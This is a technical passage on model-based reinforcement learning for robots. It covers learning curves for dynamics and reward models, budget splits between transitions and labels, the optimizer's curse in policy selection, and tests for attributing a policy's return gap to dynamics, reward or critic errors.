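Timor and colleagues measured this speed in an artificial environment with 12 state coordinates and four action coordinates. Two teacher networks with fixed random weights defined the true dynamics and reward, and two student networks learned to imitate them from recorded transitions and rewards. They trained the students on seven dataset sizes, from 2,000 to 200,000 transitions, with 100 random seeds at each size, and tested every student on 5,000 further transitions.

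The fitted curves for the mean squared error are

ε_dyn = 0.34 N_dyn^(−0.11) and ε_rew = 90.4 N_rew^(−0.96).

On these curves, a hundred times as much data lowers the reward error by a factor of 83, from 0.061 to 0.0007, but lowers the dynamics error only from 0.147 to 0.089. Halving the reward error takes about twice the data, while halving the dynamics error takes about 545 times the data. The 545 figure is very sensitive to the exponent of the dynamics curve. It would be about 2,200 with an exponent of 0.09 and about 200 with 0.13, the two ends of the paper's 95% confidence interval.

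These are squared errors averaged over typical transitions, whereas Lemma 1 uses the largest error, measured as a distance. Halving a distance means cutting its square to a quarter, which, according to the fitted curves, takes about four times as many labels but nearly 300,000 times as many transitions.

Timor and colleagues consider the difference consistent with r̂ predicting one number while f̂ predicts a whole state. But the number of outputs alone can't explain it, because if the error in each of the 12 coordinates fell as 1/N_dyn, the total error would too.

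### A slow curve or a floor?

Another possible explanation is that only the reward student can match its teacher exactly. The dynamics teacher, unlike the reward teacher, passes its output through a tanh function, which squeezes every coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. The dynamics student has no tanh, so it can't reproduce its teacher exactly, however much data it is trained on.

The mismatch is probably large. Given the teacher's random weights and 64 hidden units, the tanh inputs should typically have magnitudes of around 20 or more, and any input beyond ±2 already gives an output within 4% of ±1. Most coordinates of the next state should therefore lie near −1 or 1 and jump between them, and the student has to approximate these jumps with a limited number of linear pieces.

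An error that no data can remove looks like a slow power law over a limited range. For example, the curve

0.08 + 3/√N

has a floor of 0.08, and the rest of the error falls reasonably fast. Fitting a pure power law to this curve at the same seven data sizes gives an exponent of 0.11 and explains 94% of the variation. The published fit has the same exponent and explains 95%. The two curves differ completely in what they predict for larger datasets. The power law promises half the error at 545 times the data, while the other curve never gets there. This doesn't prove that the experiment has a floor, but its results can't rule one out.

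The paper's results on linear-quadratic tasks also suggest that dynamics models don't always learn slowly. On those tasks, the exponents were between 0.97 and 1.05 for the dynamics and between 0.99 and 1.08 for the reward, so both models learned at nearly the same speed.

Learning can still be slow on real robots. *PlayPolicy* (2026) trained a world model on a robot's autonomous play and tested how well it predicted an object's rotation 50 steps ahead. Increasing the play data from 0.54 to 5.11 hours lowered the average error from 34.96° to 28.40°, an exponent of about 0.09. Most of the gain came in the first two hours. Predicting no change gives an error of 38.60°, so the final model was only 26% better than that baseline. This measure includes errors that compound along the rollout, so the exponent's similarity to 0.11 may be a coincidence.

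Extrapolating curves of error against the amount of data is risky. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted several curves to the error of robot world models with up to 2 billion parameters and tested them on models with 4 and 8 billion. A power law with a fixed exponent and a constant floor predicted the larger models' error two to three times less accurately than a curve whose exponent changes with scale. These curves plotted error against training compute, which combines model size with training length, but assuming a fixed exponent is also risky when extrapolating to more data.

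How much data a world model needs also depends on the type of environment. *From Word to World* (2025) trained language models on between 1,000 and 160,000 recorded trajectories to predict the next state of text-based environments. Structured environments needed little data, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to capture their main dynamics. Open-ended environments needed far more data and larger models. If a model is too small for its environment, more trajectories only bring it closer to the best a model of that size can do.

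### Splitting a budget between transitions and labels

Theorem 1 of Timor and colleagues uses the learning curves to divide a fixed budget. Let c_dyn and c_rew be the costs of one transition and one label, and let α and β be the exponents of the dynamics and reward curves. The split that minimises the bound in Lemma 1 satisfies

N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) · M · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew), with M = γ L_r (1 + L_π)/(1 − γL).

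The factor M is the weight of a dynamics error in the bound relative to a reward error of the same size.

At the best split, the last unit of money reduces the bound by the same amount whether the team spends it on transitions or on labels. One per cent more transitions lowers the dynamics error by α per cent, where α is the exponent for transitions. Spending on each kind of data should therefore be proportional to its exponent times the error it still contributes to the bound. These errors depend on the sample counts, so the team has to solve for the split numerically.

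Suppose the budget pays for 200,000 samples, transitions and labels cost the same, and M = 1. According to the fitted curves, the best split is about 155,000 transitions and 45,000 labels, which leaves an error of 0.091 for the dynamics and 0.003 for the reward. The dynamics model gets most of the budget even though it learns slowly, because it accounts for almost all of the remaining error. With a budget ten times larger, the share spent on labels falls from 23% to 9%.

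The result changes considerably with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Transitions | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted curves, equal costs, M = 1 | 155,000 | 45,000 |
| Dynamics error of 0.08 + 3/√N | 134,000 | 66,000 |
| Errors as distances instead of squares | 98,000 | 102,000 |
| One label costs as much as ten transitions | 94,000 | 10,600 |

The third row gives a nearly even split and is closer to Lemma 1, which measures errors as distances. On the linear-quadratic tasks, with exponents near 1, equal costs and M = 1, the formula would give fewer transitions than labels.

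The exact ratio matters little. Under the first row's assumptions, an even split leaves total error only 3% above the minimum. Extreme ratios are the danger, and the formula can produce them. Timor and colleagues tested the formula on 30 linear-quadratic tasks using global Lipschitz constants, which are set by the steepest point of each map. Its ratio of transitions to labels was too high on every task, by a median factor of about 2,000. If the best ratio were 3.4 to 1, an error of that size would leave about 30 labels among 200,000 samples.

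Most of the overshoot remains unexplained. The paper attributes it to the global constants, but the constants it lists for these tasks put M between about 0.8 and 1.6, and in a separate check, the global constant for the dynamics inflated the dynamics coefficient by a factor of only about 2.4.

The formula worked much better when Timor and colleagues replaced the constants with measurements of how strongly the return responds to a small error in each model. In tests where the return was a curved function of the state, the predicted ratio was then typically within about 5% of the best one. The measurements require computing returns under slightly altered versions of the true dynamics, which they concede may be impractical at scale. A team can still follow the theorem's basic rule of spending more where the remaining error has a large effect and more data still reduces it.

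### More recordings of the same behaviour

The learning curves are based on the assumption that training and test data come from the same behaviour, but a policy trained in imagination soon behaves differently from the one that produced the recordings.

Nan Jiang's note on error compounding gives the condition under which accuracy on the recordings carries over to a new policy. If the new policy produces no combination of state and action more than C times as often as the recordings contain it, the average one-step error on the new policy's behaviour is at most C times the average error on the recordings. For example, if a certain grasp makes up 0.1% of the recordings but 20% of what the new policy does, C is at least 200. An average error of 0.001 on the recordings could then mean an average error of 0.2 on the new behaviour.

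More recordings of the old behaviour can reduce the average error, but they don't change C. If the old behaviour never produces the grasp, C is infinite and the guarantee gives no finite bound. If it produces the grasp once in a million transitions, a dataset of 200,000 transitions has an 18% chance of containing it. Running the new policy on the robot would record the grasp almost immediately.

*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) separates the effect of data coverage from that of data quantity. For each of two robot tasks, the experiment built two datasets, each combining the same 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 attempts by a policy, including failures. In one dataset, the attempts came from an earlier version of the policy with more varied behaviour, and in the other, from the final version. The same dynamics model predicted held-out data better when trained on the dataset with the earlier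 policy's attempts, on both tasks and at every horizon of up to three steps.

Coverage of states is not enough either, because two datasets can show an object in similar positions but differ in how many ways of moving between them they include for training f̂. *PlayPolicy* compared two policies that had learned from play in a simulated task of turning an object. One always gave the same command in the same situation, and the other was a diffusion policy that sampled from several possible commands. Their errors on held-out commands were similar, at 0.192 and 0.181 respectively. However, the diffusion policy covered 11 percentage points more of the possible orientations and 28.8 points more of the transitions (84.2% compared with 55.4%).

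Yin and colleagues found the same dependence when they increased the amount of data. Their video model kept improving as they added autonomous play, up to the full 30 hours. They argue that more success-focused recordings would mostly repeat the existing training data and reinforce the model's biases. Adding more kinds of objects also improved predictions for objects outside the training data.

Jiang proves that if f̂ is trained only on how well its rollouts predict rewards, it can need exponentially many trajectories, even in a deterministic environment with good coverage of states and actions. The loss never compares predicted states with real ones, so an error may show up only after one particular sequence of actions. If the policy that collected the data chooses between two actions at random, a given sequence of 20 actions occurs about once in a million trajectories. Training the model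 to predict the next state can reveal the same error from single transitions.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

Training often produces many saved versions of a policy, and a team may score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This kind of extra sampling makes the results misleading. Even if every score is right on average, the highest one is usually too high, because selection favours versions whose random error happened to be positive. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

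Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's score is at least as high as the truly best candidate's score, and the winner's true value is at most that candidate's true value. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best candidate's score. That error is zero on average, so the average overstatement can't be negative.

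If all candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest score is on average 0.50 too high with 100 candidates and about 0.65 too high with 1,000.

The winner's score is most inflated when the candidates are equally good, but it is still too high when they differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives corrected results for a simulation of three candidates with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the noise, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as the original paper reported, and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. At twice that spacing, the average overestimate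 falls to 0.21 standard deviations and the best candidate wins 92% of the time.

The candidate with the highest score tends to be one whose score is too high. This effect is smaller when candidates share the same errors, as neighbouring saved versions of a policy often do. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and selection adds nothing to the error.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much of the winner's apparent advantage is real. On average, the winner's true advantage over the group is h² times its apparent advantage, where h² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between candidates. Suppose the true returns of 100 candidates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the score noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. Then h² = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The winner appears to be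 0.56 above the average candidate but is only 0.11 above it. Choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random, but the score overstates the gain by a factor of five.

Selection can also make a policy worse if each step keeps any change that appears to help. Suppose a change lowers the true return by 0.1 and the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The change will appear to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about 0.05. A training loop that tries many such changes will therefore accept some of them and appear to make steady progress while the policy gets worse.

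The way a team divides its evaluation rollouts affects how much the winner's score overstates its expected return. If the return of one rollout has a standard deviation of 1 and the team divides 2,500 rollouts among 100 equally good candidates, each candidate gets 25 rollouts and its score has a standard error of 0.2. The highest score is then too high by 0.50 on average. With ten candidates, the average overstatement falls to 0.10, because each candidate gets 250 rollouts and there are fewer chances for a lucky score.

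In a world model, however, more evaluation rollouts reduce only the random error in a policy's score. In the earlier example, the world model misjudges 100 drawer policies with equal real returns by fixed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If sampling noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added, the winner's score is 0.56 too high on average. Scoring the winner again on fresh imagined rollouts removes the part caused by sampling noise and leaves an average overstatement of 0.11.

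If every candidate gets unlimited rollouts from the start, the winner's score is only 0.25 too high. But all of that excess now comes from the world model's errors, because nothing else makes the candidates' scores differ, and fresh imagined rollouts would give exactly the same score. More precise evaluation therefore reduces the total overstatement but selects more strongly for model errors.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate, which pulls high scores back towards what was plausible beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the necessary probabilities. For a world model, supplying them means knowing how large the model's errors are on policies no one has yet run in reality.

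A misfit can cause a false promise without any sampling noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fitted to perfectly randomised data recommends an action with no real benefit. In a similar example, a robot pulls on a drawer with a force t between 0 and 1. The drawer opens by t, but above a force of 0.9 the handle breaks and the drawer stays shut. The model "opening = slope × force" is fitted by least squares to pulls spread evenly over the whole range. The fitted slope is 0.73, so the model recommends full force and predicts an opening of 0.73, but at full force the handle breaks. Neither a million more pulls nor a second, independent dataset would change the slope.

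## Finding out which error is responsible

When a policy trained in imagination fails on the robot, the fault may lie in f̂, in r̂ or in the training itself. A team can narrow this down by measuring the return gap, then replacing one part of the world model at a time while keeping the policy fixed.

### Measuring the return gap

The team measures the return gap by comparing imagined and real returns. The two must cover the same kinds of starting states and the same number of steps, with the same discount factor. They should include only rewards, not the critic's estimate of what comes later. If imagined rollouts last 16 steps and real attempts last hundreds, the team can start imagined rollouts from several points along a real attempt and compare each with the 16 real steps that followed.

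The number of real attempts limits how precisely we can estimate the average real return. If the returns of single attempts have a standard deviation of 20, the average of 25 attempts has a standard error of 4, and reducing that to 1 takes 400 attempts. It is easy to run enough imagined rollouts that their sampling error hardly matters.

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) measured the gap between predicted and actual returns for an agent that plans with a learned world model. Before each step, the agent improves a few action sequences inside the model, then carries out only the first action of the best one. They tested it with a Dreamer world model on Acrobot Swingup, a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright, using three random seeds with ten test episodes each. They call the differences "quite small" and conclude that the policy may not exploit the model, probably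 because the prediction horizon is short and replanning at every step compensates for model errors.

A policy that runs without its world model can't replan. The agent's average return on this task was also only 147 out of a possible 1,000. A policy with a much higher imagined return would have been a harder test of the model.

A small gap between imagined and real return does not prove that the dynamics model f̂ and the reward model r̂ are both accurate, because their errors can cancel. If errors in f̂ lower the imagined return by 20 and errors in r̂ raise it by 20, the gap is zero. The gap can also be small because r̂ fails to predict a sparse reward and the policy never learns to earn it.

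### Swapping one model at a time

The world model has two parts, so a policy has four returns, one for each combination of learned and true parts. Suppose these returns are as follows.

| | Predicted reward r̂ | True reward r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned dynamics f̂ | 90 | 70 |
| True dynamics f | 65 | 50 |

The return gap is 90 − 50 = 40. Replacing the learned dynamics f̂ with the true dynamics f first lowers the return from 90 to 65, which assigns 25 of the gap to dynamics error. Replacing the learned reward r̂ with the true reward r then lowers it from 65 to 50, which assigns the other 15 to reward error. In the opposite order, replacing r̂ lowers the return from 90 to 70 and replacing f̂ lowers it from 70 to 50, which assigns 20 to each error.

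The two orders differ by 5, which is the *interaction* between the errors:

J(f̂, r̂) − J(f, r̂) − J(f̂, r) + J(f, r) = 90 − 65 − 70 + 50 = 5.

Part of the gap comes from the interaction between the two errors, and correcting either model removes it. For example, the reward model r̂ may overrate images in which a drawer handle has merged with the gripper, which only the dynamics model f̂ produces. The clearest report therefore lists 20 for the dynamics error alone, 15 for the reward error alone and 5 for their interaction. A team that needs to divide the whole gap between the two errors can average the results of correcting the models in each order, which gives 22.5 for dynamics and 17.5 for reward.

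The proof of Lemma 1 uses only one of the orders. Timor and colleagues measure the reward model's error at imagined states, which corresponds to 20 for each model here. Song and Cai measure it at real states, which corresponds to 25 and 15. Two teams could therefore report different causes for the same failure even if they agreed on every measurement.

### What the split means for training

The split explains why the imagined return was too high, but not necessarily why training chose a bad policy. If r̂ adds the same 15 to every policy's return, it contributes 15 to the gap but has no effect on training. Repeating the swaps for the policy as it was before training helps separate errors like this from errors that misled training. Suppose the earlier policy's four returns were as follows.

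| | Predicted reward r̂ | True reward r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned dynamics f̂ | 55 | 40 |
| True dynamics f | 50 | 35 |

Before training, the dynamics error contributed 5 to the gap between imagined and real return and the reward error contributed 15, with no interaction between them. Training raised the imagined return by 35 but the real return by only 15, so the gap grew by 20. The dynamics error alone accounted for 15 of that growth and the interaction for 5, while the reward error alone added nothing. Training mainly exploited the dynamics model, so that is the one to repair first, even though the reward model accounts for much of the final gap.

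Another experiment replaces one learned model with the true dynamics or rewards and then trains a new policy. This directly measures how much fixing that model would help, but it requires access to the true dynamics or rewards throughout training. It also doesn't explain the original gap, because the policy has changed.

### Getting the numbers without a simulator

In a physics simulator, a program can compute all four returns. With a real robot, the team can obtain them from two sets of rollouts:

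- J(f̂, r̂) comes from ordinary imagined rollouts scored by the reward model.
- J(f, r) comes from real attempts with a trusted score, such as a sensor on the drawer or a careful inspection afterwards.
- J(f, r̂) comes from running the reward model on the recordings of those same attempts, which takes no further robot time.
- J(f̂, r) comes from people who watch imagined rollouts and label what they show.

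The last number, J(f̂, r), is the hardest to get. If f̂ predicts compressed codes, a decoder has to turn them into images before raters can score them, and the decoder's mistakes may look like mistakes of f̂ or r̂. Some imagined images show impossible states, for which no score is clearly correct. Suppose a success is worth 100 and a fifth of the imagined attempts end in such an image. J(f̂, r) is then 20 points higher if these attempts all count as successes than if they all count as failures, a difference as large as either model's contribution in the example. Raters should mark impossible images separately, and the team should report J(f̂, r) under both counts.

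The other three numbers don't depend on how anyone judges an impossible image. They are enough to calculate the split into 25 and 15, so a team with little money for labels can start with them. It needs the fourth number only to calculate the interaction.

Scoring the same attempts with both r̂ and r also gives a more precise estimate of the reward's contribution, because luck in an attempt affects both scores. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 8, 25 attempts measure its average with a standard error of 1.6. Estimating the dynamics contribution requires comparing different rollouts, so with a standard deviation of 20 its standard error is at least 4. With 25 real and 25 labelled imagined attempts, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.3, so an estimate of 5 would be only modest evidence of an interaction.

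### Separating noise from bias

If the swaps suggest that the reward is responsible, the next step is to find out whether its error is random or systematic, because more labels of the same kind help only with random error.

One test is to increase K, the number of rollouts per gradient estimate, and check whether the estimate keeps getting closer to a reference gradient computed from real attempts with trusted scores. Increasing K reduces the error from fresh label noise but not the error from bias. Comparing batches of imagined rollouts only with each other is misleading, because their gradient estimates agree more closely as K grows even if they all point in the wrong direction.

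The reference gradient has its own sampling error, which also produces a plateau. Suppose one rollout has a variance of 4, the world model's error contributes 0.25, and the reference comes from 100 real attempts.

| Rollouts K | Sampling | World model | Reference | Total squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 160 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.315 |
| 1,600 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.2925 |

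The team can estimate the reference's share of the error from the variation between real attempts and subtract it. The remaining plateau of about 0.25 may come from the learned dynamics f̂ or the learned reward r̂. To isolate the reward error, the team can compute the gradient twice from the same real attempts, once with r̂ and once with trusted scores. Both gradients then use the real dynamics, so the difference between them estimates the effect of reward error alone.

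Having the same item labelled repeatedly tests the labels more directly. Suppose ten ratings of one half-open drawer average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, while a sensor measures 0.50. The standard error of the average is about 0.05, so the difference of 0.20 is unlikely to be due to chance, and the raters share a bias. The ratings should come from several people, because one person's answers can't show whether a bias is personal or shared. The repeats should also be spread among other items so that raters don't just remember their last answer.

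The team can draw a new set of labels at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, and train a new reward model on it. If they do this perhaps 20 times, the spread of the predictions shows how much r̂ depends on the particular labels it received. Querying one fixed model repeatedly doesn't show this, because it gives the same score each time. If several labels come from the same rollout or rater, the team has to resample them as a group, or the spread will be too small. Some of the spread also comes from the networks' random starting weights, and training several networks on identical labels shows how much.

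Suppose r̂ predicts 0.7 for a behaviour that is really worth 0.2. If the retrained models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.03, noise explains almost none of the error, and more labels from the same source won't help. If the standard deviation is 0.4, noise could explain most of the error.

The team needs trusted labels to find the error of 0.5. These labels should cover the trained policy's current behavior, and the team should average the errors separately for each kind of outcome so that a bias like the one towards the wrong drawer shows up. The table lists the expected result of each test for the three kinds of error.

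| Test | Fresh label noise | Noise learned by r̂ | Bias in the labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise K | Error keeps falling | Error reaches a plateau | Error reaches a plateau |
| Label an item repeatedly | Labels vary around the right value | Labels vary around the right value | Labels centre on a wrong value |
| Retrain on resampled labels | Does not apply without r̂ | Predictions vary | Predictions stay similar |
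| Compare with trusted labels | Averages agree | Errors of r̂ vary irregularly | Similar items have similar errors |

Retraining gives the same results whether the network can't represent the true reward or the labels are biased. Labelling the same examples repeatedly distinguishes the two, because the labels average out to the right value if the network is the problem.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

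An ensemble made by retraining on resampled labels can't reveal an error that all its members share, because the shared error cancels when their predictions are compared. If the true value is 0.20 and five members predict 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, their standard deviation is below 0.02, but their average is wrong by 0.50. Adding members gives a more precise estimate of the spread but doesn't change the shared error.

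Disagreement between models can still reveal missing data. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained an ensemble of reward models on a choice between two options, using data that contained only one of them. The estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the option without data, because the models' predictions varied more where no data constrained them.

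An independent check needs a different source of information, such as a sensor, another camera angle or a real attempt. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a world model used as an evaluator provides weaker evidence when it is not sufficiently independent of the system under test.

### When true dynamics make training fail

Some failures are not caused by model error. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model's next states and rewards with the true ones and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The existing methods then failed completely on most of the environments, whereas their policies should have improved if model error were the only problem.

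The cause was the combination of a critic with short rollouts from recorded states. These methods update the critic's estimate at one step by adding the reward to the discounted estimate at the next step. Some states can only be reached on the last step of a rollout, whatever the policy does. The critic's estimates for these *edge-of-reach* states help train other estimates, but no update corrects them.

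Suppose a robot moves at most one position per step, the recordings contain positions 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps. The robot can then reach position 15 only on the fifth step. If the critic initially overestimates the value of position 15 by 50, then at γ = 0.99 the updates make its estimate too high by 49.5 at position 14 and by 47.5 at position 10. The policy learns to move towards position 15, and since no rollout continues from there, training never corrects the overestimate. A neural critic can make this worse, because raising its estimate at position 14 may also raise its estimate at position 15, which then raises the one at 14 again.

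Sims and colleagues checked whether false rewards could explain the exploding values instead. That would have required rewards of around 10⁸, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the true ones. In a simple test environment, correcting the critic only at edge-of-reach states fixed the problem.

The experiment also reduced the uncertainty penalties that these methods rely on to zero, because the true dynamics have no uncertainty. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties had mostly worked by keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states, and only secondarily by countering errors in f̂. They report that their own method, which directly lowers the critic's estimates where they are uncertain, still works with the true dynamics.

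The four returns in the swap test can't reveal this error because they contain no critic estimates. The critic can be checked separately by extending an imagined rollout for hundreds of steps and comparing its total discounted reward with the critic's estimate at the start. Both numbers refer to the same f̂ and r̂, so the difference comes from the critic, apart from sampling noise and the small amount of discounted reward after the last step. This check requires only computing time. Also, with γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 10, no return can exceed 1,000, so any critic estimate above that is implausible.

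The result comes from methods that train a state-action critic on stored rollout steps. Dreamer's critic also estimates the value at the last imagined step, but it trains on recorded trajectories as well, so it may not fail in the same way.

### What followed from the result

Ni and colleagues extended the analysis and drew a conclusion that seems to contradict the usual advice to keep rollouts short. Over a rollout of H steps, the training target for the critic is

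r̂₀ + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r̂_{H−1} + γᴴ Q,

where Q is the critic's own estimate at the end. At γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and less than 0.01 after 512. Long rollouts therefore reduce the effect of the critic's errors, at the price of larger errors from f̂.

The NEUBAY method uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps without a penalty for uncertainty. It stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, and trains a policy with memory that can adapt once it has observed how the real environment behaves. On 33 benchmark datasets, NEUBAY performed about as well overall as the leading explicitly conservative methods, and it set new best results on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

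A practical test is therefore to train with several rollout lengths and compare the critic's estimates with the real return. If longer rollouts lower the estimates and raise the real return, as Ni and colleagues found, the critic was the larger problem. If they lower the real return, errors in f̂ are the more likely cause. Spieler and Behnke found that a longer planning horizon hurt performance in some environments, possibly because the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon used to train it. They also cite later work in which TD-MPC2 overestimated values, so overestimation isn't limited to offline training.

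### Test loss and image quality

Both the gap and the swaps require real attempts, so teams often rely on indicators that are easier to obtain, most commonly the dynamics model's error on held-out transitions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that the likelihood of one-step predictions does not always correlate with performance on the control task. They call this *objective mismatch* because training optimises one quantity in the hope of improving another. A model with high average accuracy can still be wrong where the task needs precision, while errors elsewhere may not affect performance.

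For example, one model might have an error of 0.01 on every transition, while another might have an error of 0.001 on 99% of transitions and 0.5 on the 1% where the gripper closes. The second has the lower average error, at 0.006, but it is worse for learning to grasp.

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey the remedies in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into categories, and describe how best to learn the model as an unresolved question. The issue has since come up in models of human behaviour. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) points out that researchers mostly judge these models by their similarity to real people, although a robot that trains with such a model needs it to produce a good policy.

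Test loss is still useful for finding gross failures and for comparing versions of a model on the transitions that the current policy makes.

Image quality is an even weaker indicator. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can hide causal and physical errors. In a 256 × 256 pixel image, a gap 3 pixels wide and 20 high between the gripper and the handle covers less than 0.1% of the picture. Filling in that gap barely changes a score averaged over all pixels, but it turns a missed grasp into a successful one. As the *PlayWorld* comparison showed, image quality scores are more informative if the test clips include many failures and the team reports the scores for those clips separately.

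### Video models as judges of policies

A stronger indicator is how well the world model ranks whole policies. To measure this, the team runs several policies in the model and on the robot, then correlates the predicted success rates with the real ones. The worst of the *PlayWorld* models reached a correlation of 0.88. With 18 policies, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.95, assuming the policies are independent and the rates are roughly normally distributed.

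A high correlation doesn't imply a small return gap. An evaluator that always predicts 50% plus half the real success rate correlates perfectly with that rate, yet rates a policy that succeeds 20% of the time at 60%. A correlation measured on policies that learned from demonstrations, as in *PlayWorld*, also doesn't show how accurately the evaluator would rate a policy that has learned to exploit the model.

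A few ordinary imagined rollouts can also miss a failure that the world model can predict. If a bag of coffee beans spills in 10% of the model's predicted futures, five samples have a 59% chance of showing no spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion world model, so the starting noise determines which future the model generates. It adjusts the noise step by step towards a video in which a vision-language model recognises a described failure, such as spilled beans. Further terms in the objective keep the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because unusual noise tends to produce implausible videos.

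With driving and robot-manipulation models, the evaluation detected 54% of important outcomes, such as task failures, without the search and 94% with it. Using these evaluations to favour safer actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%.

This method is a narrower diagnostic than the return gap. It shows whether f̂ can produce a failure, but not how often that failure would occur, because the search deliberately looks for bad outcomes. Detecting more failures may also mean more false alarms. Seo and colleagues report that, for a simulated car with known dynamics, the search produced failures only where they were plausible. But if f̂ has learned that the gripper never slips, the search may find no plausible video of a slip.

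### How strongly the return reacts to each error

A team that knows which model is at fault may still want to know how much a partial improvement would help. The measurements that improved Timor and colleagues' budget formula, which they call *value sensitivities*, address this question. With Δf = f̂ − f, the sensitivity to the dynamics is

S_f = |V(f + hΔf, r) − V(f, r)| / (h‖Δf‖),

where V is the policy's return from a given state and h is a small step size. The calculation moves the true dynamics a fraction h of the way towards the learned ones and measures how much the return changes per unit of model error. S_r does the same for the reward.

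In one of the paper's tests, the Lipschitz constant used for the dynamics was twice the locally correct value. With that constant, the budget formula was typically off by a factor of about 2, compared with 8% when it used the measured sensitivity.

The reward sensitivity gives no information beyond the swap test. With the policy and the dynamics fixed, the return is a sum of rewards, so moving the reward a tenth of the way from r to r̂ changes the return by exactly a tenth of the full difference. In the worked example, that change is 1.5 out of 15, and the team can compute it from recorded attempts.

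The dynamics sensitivity adds information because the return need not change in proportion to the dynamics. Suppose moving a tenth of the way from f to f̂ changes the return by only 0.5, while the full swap changes it by 20. The harm then grows faster than the error, perhaps because the gripper loses the handle only once the prediction is off by several millimetres. Halving the model's error could then remove much more than half of the gap.

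But in a simulator, this calculation needs another set of rollouts for each policy every time the true dynamics are altered. On a real robot it is impossible, because nobody can adjust the physics towards the model's predictions. An easier substitute is to add errors of the size seen on held-out transitions to the predictions of f̂ and measure how much the imagined return changes. This shows whether the policy depends on precise predictions. It doesn't measure the effect of the errors that the policy has learned to exploit, which may be very different from typical ones. The definition also takes absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the errors of the two models add up or cancel.

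### From symptom to next test

The table lists common symptoms, each with its most likely cause and the test to run next. Several causes can be present at once, so after fixing one, the team should measure the gap again with the new policy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High imagined return, but r̂ gives the real attempts low scores | Errors in f̂ | Replay the recorded actions in f̂ and find the step where prediction and recording separate |
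| r̂ gives high scores to real failures | Errors in r̂ | Compare r̂ with trusted labels for each kind of failure |
| Large interaction between the two swaps | r̂ overrates states that only f̂ produces | Have people label those imagined states |
| Small return gap, but a poor policy | Missed rewards, cancelling errors or weak optimisation | Run r̂ on known successes and compute all four returns |
| Critic's estimates exceed any possible return | Untrained values at the ends of rollouts | Compare the critic with long imagined rollouts, then vary the rollout length |
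| Gradient differs greatly between batches | Too few rollouts or fresh label noise | Raise K |
| Gradient error stops falling as K rises | Fixed errors in f̂ or r̂ | Score the same real attempts with r̂ and with trusted labels |
| r̂ changes when retrained on resampled labels | Too few or too noisy labels | Add independent labels and check whether the spread falls |
| r̂ barely changes when retrained, but trusted labels contradict it | Biased labels or an unsuitable network | Label the same items repeatedly |
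| Ensemble members agree, but the policy fails on the robot | An error that all members share, or a faulty critic | Record the failing policy and test every member on those recordings |
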